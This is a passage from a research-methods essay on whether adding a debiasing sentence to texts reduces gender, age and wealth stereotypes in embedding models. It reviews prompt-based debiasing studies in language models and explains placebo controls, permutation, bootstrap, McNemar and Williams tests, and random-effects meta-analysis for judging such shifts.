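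The remaining leakage probably comes from less obvious clues. Wilson and Caliskan cite earlier research that found women's résumés more often contained words like "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often contained "repaired" and "competed". Scrubbing leaves these words in place because they describe relevant experience, and a debiasing context doesn't remove them either.

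## Fairness instructions in models that write text

Researchers have tested fairness instructions far more often in chatbots and other models that write text than in embedding models. A typical experiment asks a model the same question about people from different groups, with and without a line such as "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased", and compares the answers. These experiments are the closest comparison for context injection, but models that write text have several advantages over embedding models.

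Developers train chatbots to follow many kinds of instructions, including instructions to ignore something, whereas instruction-trained embedders have mostly learned to recognize tasks. A chatbot also writes its answer one token at a time, and each token can draw on the ones before it, so it can write that gender is irrelevant and then use that statement in its decision. An embedder processes the text once and outputs a vector. A chatbot can also decline to answer, while an embedder gives every text a vector with some position between "she" and "he".

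Chatbots can give fair answers without representing people more neutrally. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports that models treated groups fairly in mortgage decisions while their internal representations still separated the groups. An embedding is itself an internal representation, so the model has no later step in which to suppress the difference.

### Hiring and pay

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues asked a model to make decisions about matters such as hiring and credit, and added sentences to the questions to reduce discrimination. Telling the model to ignore demographics, or that discrimination is illegal, greatly reduced the differences in its decisions between groups. The new decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, so the instructions hadn't made the answers arbitrary.

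Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated such tests with more realistic prompts. They added a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Models that had seemed unbiased now had differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, even though every prompt contained an anti-bias instruction. The differences favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. This resembles Uriot's over-compensation, but the instructions may not have caused it. More importantly for context injection, a remedy that works on a bare template can fail on a full text, and Uriot's association tests used only bare templates.

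Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, tested economic advice for people in India's technology sector. They gave nine models otherwise identical questions about salaries, raises, job offers and freelance prices, changing only one detail about the person, such as caste, religion, gender or disability. If the model suggests amounts *S*ₐ and *S*ᵦ for two versions, the gap between them is

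$$\Delta\%=\frac{|S_a-S_b|}{(S_a+S_b)/2}\times 100$$

The average gap was 20.2%. For one of the tasks, estimating a new graduate's salary, the researchers also added "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. In English, the average gap fell in seven models and rose in two, GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, although the rise in DeepSeek V3.2 was negligible. In Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, it fell in eight models and rose in GLM 5.1. Sarvam 105B had the largest drop in English, from 46.8% to 34.9%, which is still a very large gap.

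The formula ignores which group gets the higher amount, so it counts erratic answers as well as consistent prejudice. Sarvam's answers were especially erratic. In the English tasks, its rankings of the groups under different wordings of a question were almost unrelated. Much of its improvement may therefore come from steadier answers rather than weaker stereotypes. A model could also reduce the gap by suggesting similar salaries for everyone, whatever their grades. Nair and colleagues measure how strongly answers depend on qualifications, but they report the fairness instruction's effect only on the gap.

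Noise can also make a debiasing instruction appear to increase bias. In *Does the Outfit Change the Price?* (2026), models that accept images estimated the value of the same cheap necklace in different photographs. Claude Fable 5 valued it 3.32 times as highly in a formal photograph as in one taken in a yard, and a debiasing instruction reduced this ratio to 2.58. For GPT-5.6, the ratio rose from 1.33 to 1.52 with the instruction, but the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a 10% decrease to a 45% increase. Each average valuation came from at most ten answers.

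### Evasive answers and lost usefulness

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, examined whether models that appear less biased have just stopped answering. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Some questions give enough information to choose a person, and for the rest the correct answer is "unknown". One debiasing prompt ended the question with "The answer that does not contain bias about", followed by the type of bias.

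| | Correct on unclear questions | Correct on clear questions | "Unknown" on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35.9% | 77.3% | 13.4% |
| Mistral-7B with debiasing prompt | 90.0% | 17.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.6% | 89.1% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3.5 with debiasing prompt | 93.2% | 52.7% | 44.5% |

The improvement on unclear questions is real, because "unknown" is the right answer there. But the models also gave that answer when the text told them whom to choose. BBQ's standard bias scores don't penalize this:

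$$s_{\text{clear}}=2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}}-1$$

$$s_{\text{unclear}}=(1-\text{accuracy})\,s_{\text{clear}}$$

The first score leaves out all "unknown" answers. The second also depends on accuracy, which is the share of unclear questions that the model answers with "unknown". Raising that share from 36% to 90%, as happened with Mistral, lowers the second score by 84% even if the first doesn't change. When Mistral did choose a person in an unclear question, it chose the stereotyped one 60% of the time without the debiasing prompt and 56% with it.

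Yang and colleagues then removed the "unknown" option. With the debiasing prompt, Mistral's choices on unclear questions were almost evenly balanced, with 51% stereotyped, down from 58%. This suggests that the prompt did more than make the model evasive. However, accuracy on clear questions fell from 88% to 66%, and more frequent guessing could explain both changes.

An embedder can't answer "unknown", but compression has a similar effect, because it can shrink the raw stereotype gap along with differences that search relies on. A test of context injection should therefore measure search quality as well as bias.

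Another of their tests, StereoSet, is closer to embedding because it uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each option rather than a written answer. A score of 50 means that the model prefers stereotyped and anti-stereotyped statements equally often. On the version where the options are follow-up sentences, Mistral began at 50.2. The debiasing prompt moved it to 34.0, creating a bias toward anti-stereotyped statements in a model that had almost none on this measure. Its score for preferring relevant statements over irrelevant ones also fell, from 73 to 47.

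Fairness instructions can also suppress differences that matter. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) uses 16,000 questions to test whether models distinguish between groups only when they should. For example, a model should recognize that the US military draft applies to men and not to women. Wang, Phan and colleagues found that debiasing prompts can make models worse at recognizing such differences. A debiasing context could similarly harm searches about maternity care or the experiences of fathers.

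### Placebo sentences and reversed stereotypes

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) included placebo sentences in *Bias after Prompting*, which makes their evidence especially useful. They asked four models which of two people a pronoun referred to in sentences with stereotyped occupations. For each of 40 occupations, they took the rate at which the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male and subtracted the rate when it was female. Selection bias is the average absolute difference across occupations. They also calculated how closely the pattern of differences matched the model's bias before it received the task as a multiple-choice question. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

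| Method | Selection bias | Correlation with original pattern |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| Placebo sentences, such as "all people are alive" | 28.9% | 0.98 |
| Debiasing instruction | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| Asking the model to correct its answer | 29.6% | 0.97 |
| Asking first with neutral placeholders | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| Anti-stereotypes about "most" members of an occupation | 9.3% | −0.47 |
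| Anti-stereotypes about "all" members of an occupation | 18.1% | −0.62 |

The ordinary instruction reduced bias by 2 points relative to no added text and by 3 points relative to the placebo sentences. The anti-stereotypes, such as "most flutists are men", worked much better because they pushed in the opposite direction. The version with "all" overcorrected, so the model did better on sentences that contradicted a stereotype (95% correct) than on those that fitted one (80%). Similarly, an affirmative context can easily move an embedding but may still be a poor way to make it neutral.

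The most effective method first hid the stereotyped terms behind neutral placeholders, then asked the question again with the original words. For embeddings, the nearest equivalent is scrubbing, which also removes cues instead of instructing the model to ignore them. This prompting method reduced average accuracy from 95% to 90%. It also transferred poorly, as the correlation with the original pattern was still 0.88 in Llama 3 70B, 0.93 in Falcon 40B and 0.95 in Mistral 7B.

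Sivakumar and colleagues treat a high correlation as evidence that bias persists, but bias can shrink without lowering the correlation. In Llama 3 70B, presenting the task as a multiple-choice question reduced selection bias from 22.0% to 9.9%, but the correlation stayed at 0.94. The occupations stayed in almost the same order, but the differences between them shrank by more than half.

### Irrelevant facts about a person

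A fairness instruction should also stop irrelevant facts from affecting a judgment. In *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, Nam and Demszky (2026) measured this effect with 669 transcripts of US school lessons. Seven models rated the teaching, usually on a scale from 1 to 7, after reading either a favourable or an unfavourable statement about the teacher. The ratings should have matched because the transcript was the same, but statements about the teacher's education changed one model's average rating by 1.48 points. When the user mentioned their own rating, the effect reached 2.82 points.

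They then tried several remedies, including the instruction "Only consider information relevant to the task" and a request to write out the reasoning along with the rating. The table shows how much GPT-5's ratings differed between the two versions of a statement. The user's role was either the teacher in the lesson or a coach evaluating it.

| Statement and rating | No remedy | Instruction | Written reasoning |
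|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's experience, classroom management | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Teacher's experience, instructional support | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| User's role, classroom management | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| User's role, instructional support | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The instruction made little difference. Written reasoning helped in three of these cases and hurt in the other.

The commercial models agreed better with expert ratings than the small open models did, but irrelevant statements often changed their ratings more. Changing the stated teaching experience moved Gemini's ratings of classroom management by 1.06 points and those of the two Llama models by less than 0.4. The higher-ranked embedders that Uriot found more responsive to context may likewise respond more to details that should not matter.

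Further training was more effective than prompting. Nam and Demszky trained four open models on expert ratings and also trained them to prefer the reasoning they had produced without the irrelevant statement. This reduced the influence of such statements by 84% on average. Two simpler training methods often removed the influence completely, but only because the models then gave every transcript the same rating, so a perfect bias score doesn't show that a model's ratings are useful.

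Giving a model more details relevant to the task may reduce bias more than an instruction does. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), the average bias was 0.19 when the model was given a vague description of a student and 0.07 when it was given concrete measures of performance. This fits the earlier finding that gender affected résumé rankings more often when the résumé contained only a name and job title. Adding real details to a text before embedding it might reduce the influence of a stereotype, but it would also change what the text is about.

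### Reasoning and removal

The main advantage these models have over embedders is that they can reason in writing, but this doesn't consistently reduce bias. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that written reasoning was the most effective of several prompting methods for reducing bias when models label texts. It reduced one measure of leniency towards hate speech from 0.316 to 0.202 in the model Zephyr, but slightly increased it in two other models. In *Self-Debias* (2026), researchers made a model begin its reasoning with a stereotype. Even when the model then acknowledged the stereotype, it usually justified it and reached a discriminatory conclusion.

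Fairness instructions can also help when a model doesn't write out its reasoning. Nair and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could, and the instruction still reduced most gaps. An instruction could therefore still work in an embedder, even though it processes the text in a single pass, but the models in this study had the advantage of being trained to follow instructions.

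Embedding models do have an advantage for removing information. Karvonen and Marks found directions inside writing models that corresponded to race and gender, and moved each internal vector to the midpoint between the groups along those directions. This usually reduced differences in interview rates to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5, including in the realistic prompts where instructions had failed. Their method requires access to the model's internal vectors, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. Users of an embedding service receive the vector and can correct it in a similar way, although Gonen and Goldberg's warning about remaining associations still applies.

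## Testing for a shift in one model

Whether a debiasing context works in a particular model is a question about change. Did the context reduce the stereotype gap, by how much, and by more than a placebo context would have? If *G* is the gap in one version of the texts, the total change has two parts:

$$G_{\text{debiasing}}-G_{\text{baseline}}=(G_{\text{placebo}}-G_{\text{baseline}})+(G_{\text{debiasing}}-G_{\text{placebo}})$$

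The first bracket is the effect of adding any sentence of that length and form, including compression. The second is the net change, which a user can attribute to the debiasing context. Uriot's experiment had no placebo context, so it can show only the sum of the two.

### Why two p-values don't answer the question

Uriot used p-values to judge whether debiasing had worked. But Gelman and Stern (2006) pointed out, in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, that a change in significance is often not itself significant. So if a model's bias is significant at baseline but not with the debiasing context, that alone doesn't show that the context removed the bias.

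*Banishing "Black/White Thinking"*, a teaching article, applies their numbers to two invented drugs that help mice stay on a rotating rod. Drug A adds 25 seconds and drug B adds 10, each with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 10 seconds. Only drug A's effect is significant (p = 0.012, compared with 0.32 for drug B). The difference between the drugs is 15 seconds with a standard error of about 14, so chance could easily explain it. According to the blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), two identical experiments can produce p-values as different as 0.2 and 0.005.

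Adding a placebo doesn't help if researchers test it separately. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, describe a trial of an anti-ageing cream. Wrinkles improved significantly with the cream (p = 0.013) but not with the placebo (p = 0.11), and the researchers concluded that the cream worked, although the difference between the two improvements was not significant. Bland and Altman then simulated 10,000 trials of two equally effective treatments. In 37% of them, one group improved significantly and the other did not, whereas a valid test would give a false positive only 5% of the time. If each separate test has a probability *P* of finding an improvement, the probability that exactly one of them does is 2*P*(1 − *P*), which reaches 50% when *P* is one half.

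The reverse mistake is to dismiss a real shift because some bias remains. If nearly every occupation moves a little towards the other type and the gap falls from 0.14 to 0.10, both the change and the remaining gap may be statistically significant. A test for bias would then be significant both before and after context injection, so it would not detect the improvement.

### Embedding each word in five versions

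A better design embeds every tested word in five versions of the same text and compares them word by word.

| Version | Added sentence | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | Measures the original stereotype |
| Placebo | This person's postcode is unknown. | Measures the effect of adding a sentence |
| Debiasing | This person's gender is unknown. | Measures the effect of the remedy |
| Affirmative, female | This person is a woman. | Checks that the measure responds to gender |
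| Affirmative, male | This person is a man. | Checks the same in the other direction |

Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) advise in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* that a control should match the treatment in everything except the feature under study. The placebo and debiasing contexts above differ in a single noun, but the researcher should still check that the model splits them into the same number of tokens. Adding the control "This person's gender is known" would separate the effect of mentioning gender from the effect of calling it unknown.

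The affirmative contexts also provide a scale for the size of a shift. Suppose "nurse" has an association difference of 0.20 with the female context and −0.10 with the male one. If the debiasing context lowers the difference from 0.12 to 0.09, the shift is a tenth of that range. Some of Uriot's models placed every text on the female side even after "This person is a man". In such a model, counting the words on each side can't measure debiasing reliably.

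In *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026), a study with a similar design, each test item serves as its own control. This makes small changes easier to detect, because much of the variation between occupations cancels out. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard errors of the gap in two versions, and *r* is the correlation between the two estimates, the standard error of the change is

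$$\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2-2\,r\,s_1s_2}$$

If both versions have a standard error of 0.010 and their correlation is 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.0045. Treating the two versions as unrelated samples would give 0.014, about three times as much.

### Testing the change in the gap

The following invented example has two female-typed and four male-typed jobs. The first three columns of numbers are association differences.

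| Job | Baseline | Placebo | Debiasing | Change from placebo | Movement towards the other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| receptionist | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| engineer | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| mechanic | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| plumber | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| pilot | −0.03 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

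The stereotype gap is 0.15 at baseline, 0.11 with the placebo and 0.07 with the debiasing context. Half of the total reduction therefore comes from adding any sentence at all.

Compared with the placebo, the debiasing context moved every job towards the female words. Most of this is a common shift, which the test has to remove. If δᵢ is the change in job *i*, the common shift β is the midpoint between the average changes of the two types:

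$$\beta=\tfrac12\left(\operatorname{mean}_{A_1}\delta+\operatorname{mean}_{A_2}\delta\right)$$

$$x_i=\begin{cases}\beta-\delta_i & \text{for female-typed jobs}\\ \delta_i-\beta & \text{for male-typed jobs}\end{cases}$$

Here β is 0.05, and the last column of the table gives *x*ᵢ, which is positive when a job moves towards the other type. The average of *x*ᵢ is always half the reduction in the gap, however many jobs each type has. Without the subtraction, lists of unequal length would distort the average. For example, with Uriot's 18 female-typed and 30 male-typed jobs, a quarter of any common shift towards the female words would look like debiasing.

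A sign-flip permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the average. If the debiasing context affected the gap no more than the placebo did, each *x*ᵢ would be about as likely to be negative as positive. The test flips the signs at random *N* times, recalculates the average each time, and counts how often it is at least as far from zero as the real one:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of flips with }|\bar x^{*}|\ge|\bar x|}{1+N}$$

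Six jobs allow only 64 patterns of signs, so a program can try them all instead of flipping signs at random. Only two patterns, all positive and all negative, match the real result, so the p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03. The test is approximate because it estimates β from the same jobs. Shuffling the labels "female-typed" and "male-typed" among the changes δᵢ is a useful check, since it doesn't require β.

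A p-value doesn't give the size of the change, but a bootstrap interval does. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 18 jobs at random from the female-typed list and 30 from the male-typed list, allowing repeats.
2. Keep each job's values from all versions together.
3. Recalculate the difference between the debiasing gap and the placebo gap.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

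An interval that excludes zero indicates a net change, and its ends show how small or large that change could be. Dividing the change by the baseline gap makes it easier to interpret. *GGSS* (2026), a study of debiasing in models that process images and text, used both sign-flip tests and bootstrap intervals. It reports that one method reduced the gap between "nurse" and "doctor" by 96%, with an interval from 57% to 118%. The upper end is above 100% because the data are also compatible with a slight reversal of the stereotype.

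The bootstrap is less reliable with few words. *PTEB* (2025), which tests embedding models on paraphrased texts, cites recommended minimums ranging from 20 to 200 observations. Uriot's female-typed list has only 18 jobs, so an interval based on it is only approximate.

A placebo may also compress the differences between texts more or less than the debiasing context does. To check for this, the researcher can subtract the average text vector in each version before calculating the similarities. Suppose that the added sentence affects the vector only through averaging. With *w* as the sentence's share of the tokens, *c* as its average token vector, and a bar for the average over all jobs, the centred vector is

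$$e'-\bar e'=\big[(1-w)e+wc\big]-\big[(1-w)\bar e+wc\big]=(1-w)(e-\bar e)$$

Cosine similarity ignores the factor (1 − *w*), so the centred gap would stay the same. If the gap changes, averaging alone can't explain the change. This holds exactly only if every job has the same number of tokens and the model returns vectors without rescaling them.

*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) shows why the check matters. One kind of fine-tuning appeared to increase gender bias greatly, but the difference was unstable after centring and similar adjustments, and sometimes reversed.

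### Counting the words that switch sides

When a study publishes only how many words fall on their stereotyped side, McNemar's test can assess the change. It ignores the words that stay on the same side. Let *b* be the number that leave their stereotyped side and *c* the number that move onto it. If the context had no systematic effect, each switch would be equally likely to go either way, and the exact p-value would be

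$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

with a maximum of 1. At least six words have to switch, all in the same direction, before the p-value can fall below 0.05. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider this version too cautious and recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split:

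$$p_{\text{mid}}=p-\binom{b+c}{b}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

When *b* and *c* are equal, the mid-p value is 1 minus half that probability. In the 9,595 scenarios that Fagerland and colleagues examined, the mid-p test's false alarm rate never exceeded the nominal 5%. The exact test's rate was usually below 3%, so it misses more real changes.

Uriot's paper gives totals but not which side each word fell on, so applying the test to its results takes some reconstruction. In one model, here called A, 46 of 48 occupations were on their stereotyped side at baseline and at most 33 were with the debiasing context. If the count is 33, the net loss is 13. Only two occupations were off their stereotyped side at baseline, so at most two could have moved onto it. The possible splits between occupations that moved off their stereotyped side and those that moved onto it are therefore 13 to 0, 14 to 1, and 15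 to 2. The table gives the same calculation for a second model, B, on gender and on age.

| | Model A, gender | Model B, gender | Model B, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped at baseline | 46 of 48 | 45 of 48 | 23 of 29 |
| Stereotyped with debiasing context | 33 | 41 | 17 |
| Possible switches | 13–0 to 15–2 | 4–0 to 7–3 | 6–0 to 12–6 |
| Exact p-value for the change | 0.0002 to 0.0023 | 0.13 to 0.34 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
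| Mid-p value for the change | 0.0001 to 0.0013 | 0.06 to 0.23 | 0.02 to 0.17 |
| p-value for the remaining bias | 0.013 | below 0.000001 | 0.46 |

The shift in gender bias is clear in model A but not in model B, and both models remain biased. Model B's age bias was highly significant at baseline (p = 0.001) and not significant afterwards, yet the evidence that it changed is weak, which is the problem Gelman and Stern described. Looking only at significance before and after would suggest that the debiasing context worked for age in model B and failed for gender in model A, even though the evidence for a change is much stronger in model A.

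These figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that there were 29 age traits, which fits the published shares, although Uriot's lists contain 31. The second is that the published count is the number of stereotyped placements, whereas Uriot reports the larger of that number and the number of words on the *T*₁ side (female or old). The second assumption matters little for model A, because a lower stereotyped count would only strengthen the evidence of a shift. It could change the conclusion for model B's gender results, because if 41 is the number of jobs leaning female, at most 25 placements are stereotyped and the shift is large.

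A clear shift in placements also doesn't prove that the stereotype weakened, because a common shift can move words across the midpoint without changing the gap. In the invented example above, three of the six jobs switch sides relative to the placebo, mostly because of the common shift. McNemar's test therefore works best as a supplement to the tests of the gap.

### Comparing two correlations

Uriot's other measure correlates the occupations' positions along a gender direction with volunteers' ratings. The correlations at baseline and with the debiasing context share the same ratings, so a test for two separate samples would be wrong. The calculation needs a third correlation, *r*₁₂, between the positions in the two versions. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the correlations with the ratings and *n* is the number of occupations, Williams's test is

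$$t=(r_1-r_2)\sqrt{\frac{(n-3)(1+r_{12})}{2R+\bar r^{\,2}\,\frac{n-3}{n-1}\,(1-r_{12})^3}}$$

$$R=1-r_1^2-r_2^2-r_{12}^2+2r_1r_2r_{12}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of *r*₁ and *r*₂, and *t* has *n* − 3 degrees of freedom. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, compared ten such tests in simulations. Five were acceptable with normally distributed data, and Williams's was the most accurate overall. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, provide a free program that runs all ten and also gives a confidence interval for the difference.

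In one of Uriot's models, the correlation for gender fell from 0.61 to 0.02. Uriot doesn't report *r*₁₂, but the drop is large enough to detect without it. With 48 occupations, *t* would be about 3.4 and the p-value about 0.001 even if the two sets of positions were unrelated. A positive *r*₁₂ would make the evidence stronger.

For smaller changes, statistical significance can depend on the missing *r*₁₂. If Uriot lists the models in the same order for both measures, the correlation in model A fell from 0.66 to 0.52. The p-value would be about 0.17 if *r*₁₂ were 0.6, 0.06 if it were 0.8, and 0.006 if it were 0.9. The modest drop is compatible with much of model A's shift in placements being common to all jobs, since a common shift doesn't affect a correlation. If each occupation's position in each version were published, readers could calculate *r*₁₂ and check how much of the shift was common.

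None of the five acceptable tests was reliable with every kind of non-normal data that García‐Pérez tried. Ratings of stereotyped jobs may well cluster near the two ends of the scale, so it is sensible to add a permutation test. This test standardizes the positions within each version, randomly swaps or keeps each occupation's two values, and recalculates the difference between the correlations. The same tests can compare the debiasing context with the placebo.

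### Where the uncertainty comes from

An embedding model normally returns the same vector for the same text, so repeating the experiment adds no information. The uncertainty comes from the choice of words and wordings. A p-value describes how easily the result could arise if the tested jobs were a random sample of similar jobs. If a user cares only about these 48 jobs and this exact sentence, the measured change is the answer and needs no significance test.

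The jobs are not a random sample, however. Uriot chose them by hand, and the list includes "socialite", "maestro" and "magician". Many are also closely related, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent words. If jobs come in groups of *m* and the changes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of jobs is roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

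For 48 jobs in groups of four with a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 19. If the 13 jobs that switched in model A belonged to only five families, and each family moved together, the evidence would be closer to five switches against none, which has an exact p-value of 0.06. Resampling whole families in the bootstrap, instead of single jobs, accounts for this correlation.

All the jobs also share the same 40 group words. If the debiasing context happens to bring texts closer to "mistress" or "master", every association difference changes, and resampling the jobs can't show why. The researcher can resample the group words too, or leave out one pair at a time and see whether the result holds.

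Treating every similarity as a separate observation would overstate the sample size. Uriot's design produces 1,920 similarities between jobs and group words in each version, but they come from only 48 jobs. In a study of biographies, Yadav found that an initial test had treated hundreds of millions of pairwise similarities as independent, although they came from a few thousand biographies. That test gave a p-value of almost zero for a difference of 0.0046. Yadav replaced it with a paired test across 28 professions.

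Averaging the similarities first does not completely solve the problem. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, simulated data without any bias and found that common measures often still suggested bias. They attribute this to short word lists and to significance tests that treat averages as raw data, which hides the variation among individual similarities. They instead use a hierarchical model, which estimates the associations at several levels at once and carries the uncertainty through to the result. They also add neutral words for comparison. In a test of context injection, jobs without a clear stereotype could be the neutral words, because they should show the common shift but not move systematically towards either type.

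Researchers should choose the word lists before anyone looks at the results. If they select the jobs with the strongest stereotypical lean at baseline, some will lean that far partly because of a quirk of the baseline wording, so almost any new sentence will tend to bring them back towards the middle. Makin and Orban de Xivry call this kind of selection circular analysis. Choosing whichever measure gives the best p-value causes a similar problem, so researchers should also name the main test in advance. The net change in the gap is a good choice because it removes the common shift and includes the placebo.

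### Checking that search still works

A smaller gap is of little use if the embeddings perform worse on the tasks they are used for. According to *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025), hard debiasing reduced accuracy in sorting words into categories from 0.949 to 0.855. Context injection could cause a similar loss through compression.

The check should use ordinary searches with known correct answers, and add the context to queries or documents exactly as the application will. It should also include the placebo, to show whether any loss comes from the extra words or from the mention of gender. Myntti and colleagues ran a similar check after fine-tuning their models to follow instructions, and found only small differences on a broad set of English embedding tasks.

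A non-significant difference in accuracy is not enough to show that debiasing preserved performance. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) compares accuracy before and after debiasing, reports a p-value of 0.567, and concludes that performance did not degrade. But a small or noisy test can give the same p-value even when performance has dropped.

Suppose a model ranks the right document first for 350 of 500 queries at baseline and for 345 with the debiasing context, having lost 20 and gained 15. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.50. The measured loss is 1 percentage point, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.3. A user who can accept a loss of at most 2 points still doesn't know whether the context is safe to use.

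The solution is to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and require the whole interval to stay within it. *GGSS* reports the figures needed to check its own method this way. Scores on a general test changed by at most 0.6 points, and the intervals for paired differences on individual questions stayed within 1.9 points. A competing method that also reduced bias lowered one model's score by up to 6.1 points.

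## Judging the effect across models and wordings

A debiasing context that works in one model may fail in another, and a slight rewording may change the result. Making a general claim, such as "context injection reduces gender stereotypes in embedding models", means treating the tested models as a sample of all models and the tested sentence as a sample of all the sentences a user might write. Uriot's association tests covered 19 models but used only one debiasing context for each subject.

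### Counting the models that improve

The simplest check is a sign test over models, which compares the number of models in which bias fell with the number in which it rose, leaving out ties. Its p-value is the probability that tossing a fair coin once for each remaining model would give a split at least as uneven. This is the same calculation as McNemar's exact test, with models in place of words.

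The projection measure used by Uriot suits the test because a common shift doesn't affect it. With the debiasing context, the correlation with human ratings for gender fell in 14 models, rose in four and stayed the same in one. A sign test on the 18 models that changed gives a two-sided p-value of 2 × 4,048/262,144, or 0.03, because 4,048 of the 262,144 possible sequences of 18 coin tosses have four heads or fewer. The table gives the same calculation for all three subjects, along with the mean change and its 95% interval.

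| | Fell | Rose | Unchanged | p-value | p-value after Holm's correction | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14 | 4 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.09 | −0.13 (−0.24 to −0.03) |
| Wealth | 13 | 6 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.06) |
| Age | 12 | 6 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.33 | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) |

Running three tests makes it more likely that at least one will produce a low p-value by chance. Holm's correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by three and the next by two, and leaving the largest unchanged. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. After the correction, the result for gender is no longer significant at the 5% level.

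The recount suggests that adding the debiasing context lowered the correlation moderately on average for gender, with weaker evidence of a drop for the other two subjects. Uriot concluded that the context had little effect on this measure, because the models' correlations with and without it were closely related. But that relationship shows only that the models kept roughly the same order. It would be perfect even if the correlation fell by 0.2 in every model.

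The sign test may understate the effect, because Uriot reports correlations without their sign and a value near zero can hardly fall. Three of the four models in which the gender correlation rose had started at 0.17 or below. The correlation fell in all 11 models where it was significant at baseline, although selecting models with a high baseline makes a drop more likely.

A more serious problem is that the drop may have little to do with the meaning of the debiasing context, "This person's gender is unknown." The affirmative context "This person is a woman" is a rough substitute for the missing placebo. It lowered the gender correlation in 13 of the 19 models, and in 12 models the correlation was lower with this sentence than with the debiasing context. A split of 12 to 7 has a p-value of 0.36, so these figures don't show that the debiasing context disrupts the stereotyped order of occupations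 more than a sentence that names a gender.

The published counts of occupations seem to show a different result. For gender, the share fell in nine models, rose in nine and stayed the same in one. However, the shares with and without the debiasing context are different statistics, because only the one with it uses the larger of Uriot's two counts. In the four models where the share started at 0.38, it rose to 1.00, but all 48 texts may have leaned female both times. In that case, the whole rise comes from the change of statistic.

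Counting stereotyped placements both times doesn't solve the problem. If a share of 1.00 means that every text leaned female, as Uriot assumes, this count fell in at least 12 models and rose in at most two, which gives a p-value of 0.013 or lower. But in three of the 12, it fell because all 48 texts ended up on the female side, which could reflect a shift common to all the texts. The same results can suggest no effect or a clear one, depending on which count is used, and neither count measures the stereotype gap.

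### The average effect and its spread

A sign test gives a change of 0.01 as much weight as a change of 0.50. Random-effects meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to combine clinical trials, also accounts for the size and precision of each result. It assumes that the true effect differs from model to model and estimates both the average effect and how much it varies across models.

Let *y*ᵢ be the net change in the stereotype gap in model *i*, *s*ᵢ its standard error from the bootstrap, and *k* the number of models. The first step is to check whether the results differ by more than their standard errors would explain:

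$$Q=\sum_i w_i(y_i-\bar y_w)^2,\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{s_i^2}$$

Here $\bar y_w$ is the average of the changes weighted by *w*ᵢ. If all models had the same true effect, *Q* would be about *k* − 1. Any excess gives an estimate of the between-model variance τ²:

$$\tau^2=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i-\sum w_i^2/\sum w_i}\right)$$

The average effect and its standard error are then

$$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum v_i y_i}{\sum v_i},\qquad SE=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum v_i}},\qquad v_i=\frac{1}{s_i^2+\tau^2}$$

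A confidence interval around this average shows how precisely the researcher has estimated the mean. As *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* explains, it says nothing about how much the effects vary. A user who is about to try the context in a new model needs a prediction interval, which estimates the range of true effects in comparable models:

$$\hat\mu\pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\tau^2+SE^2}$$

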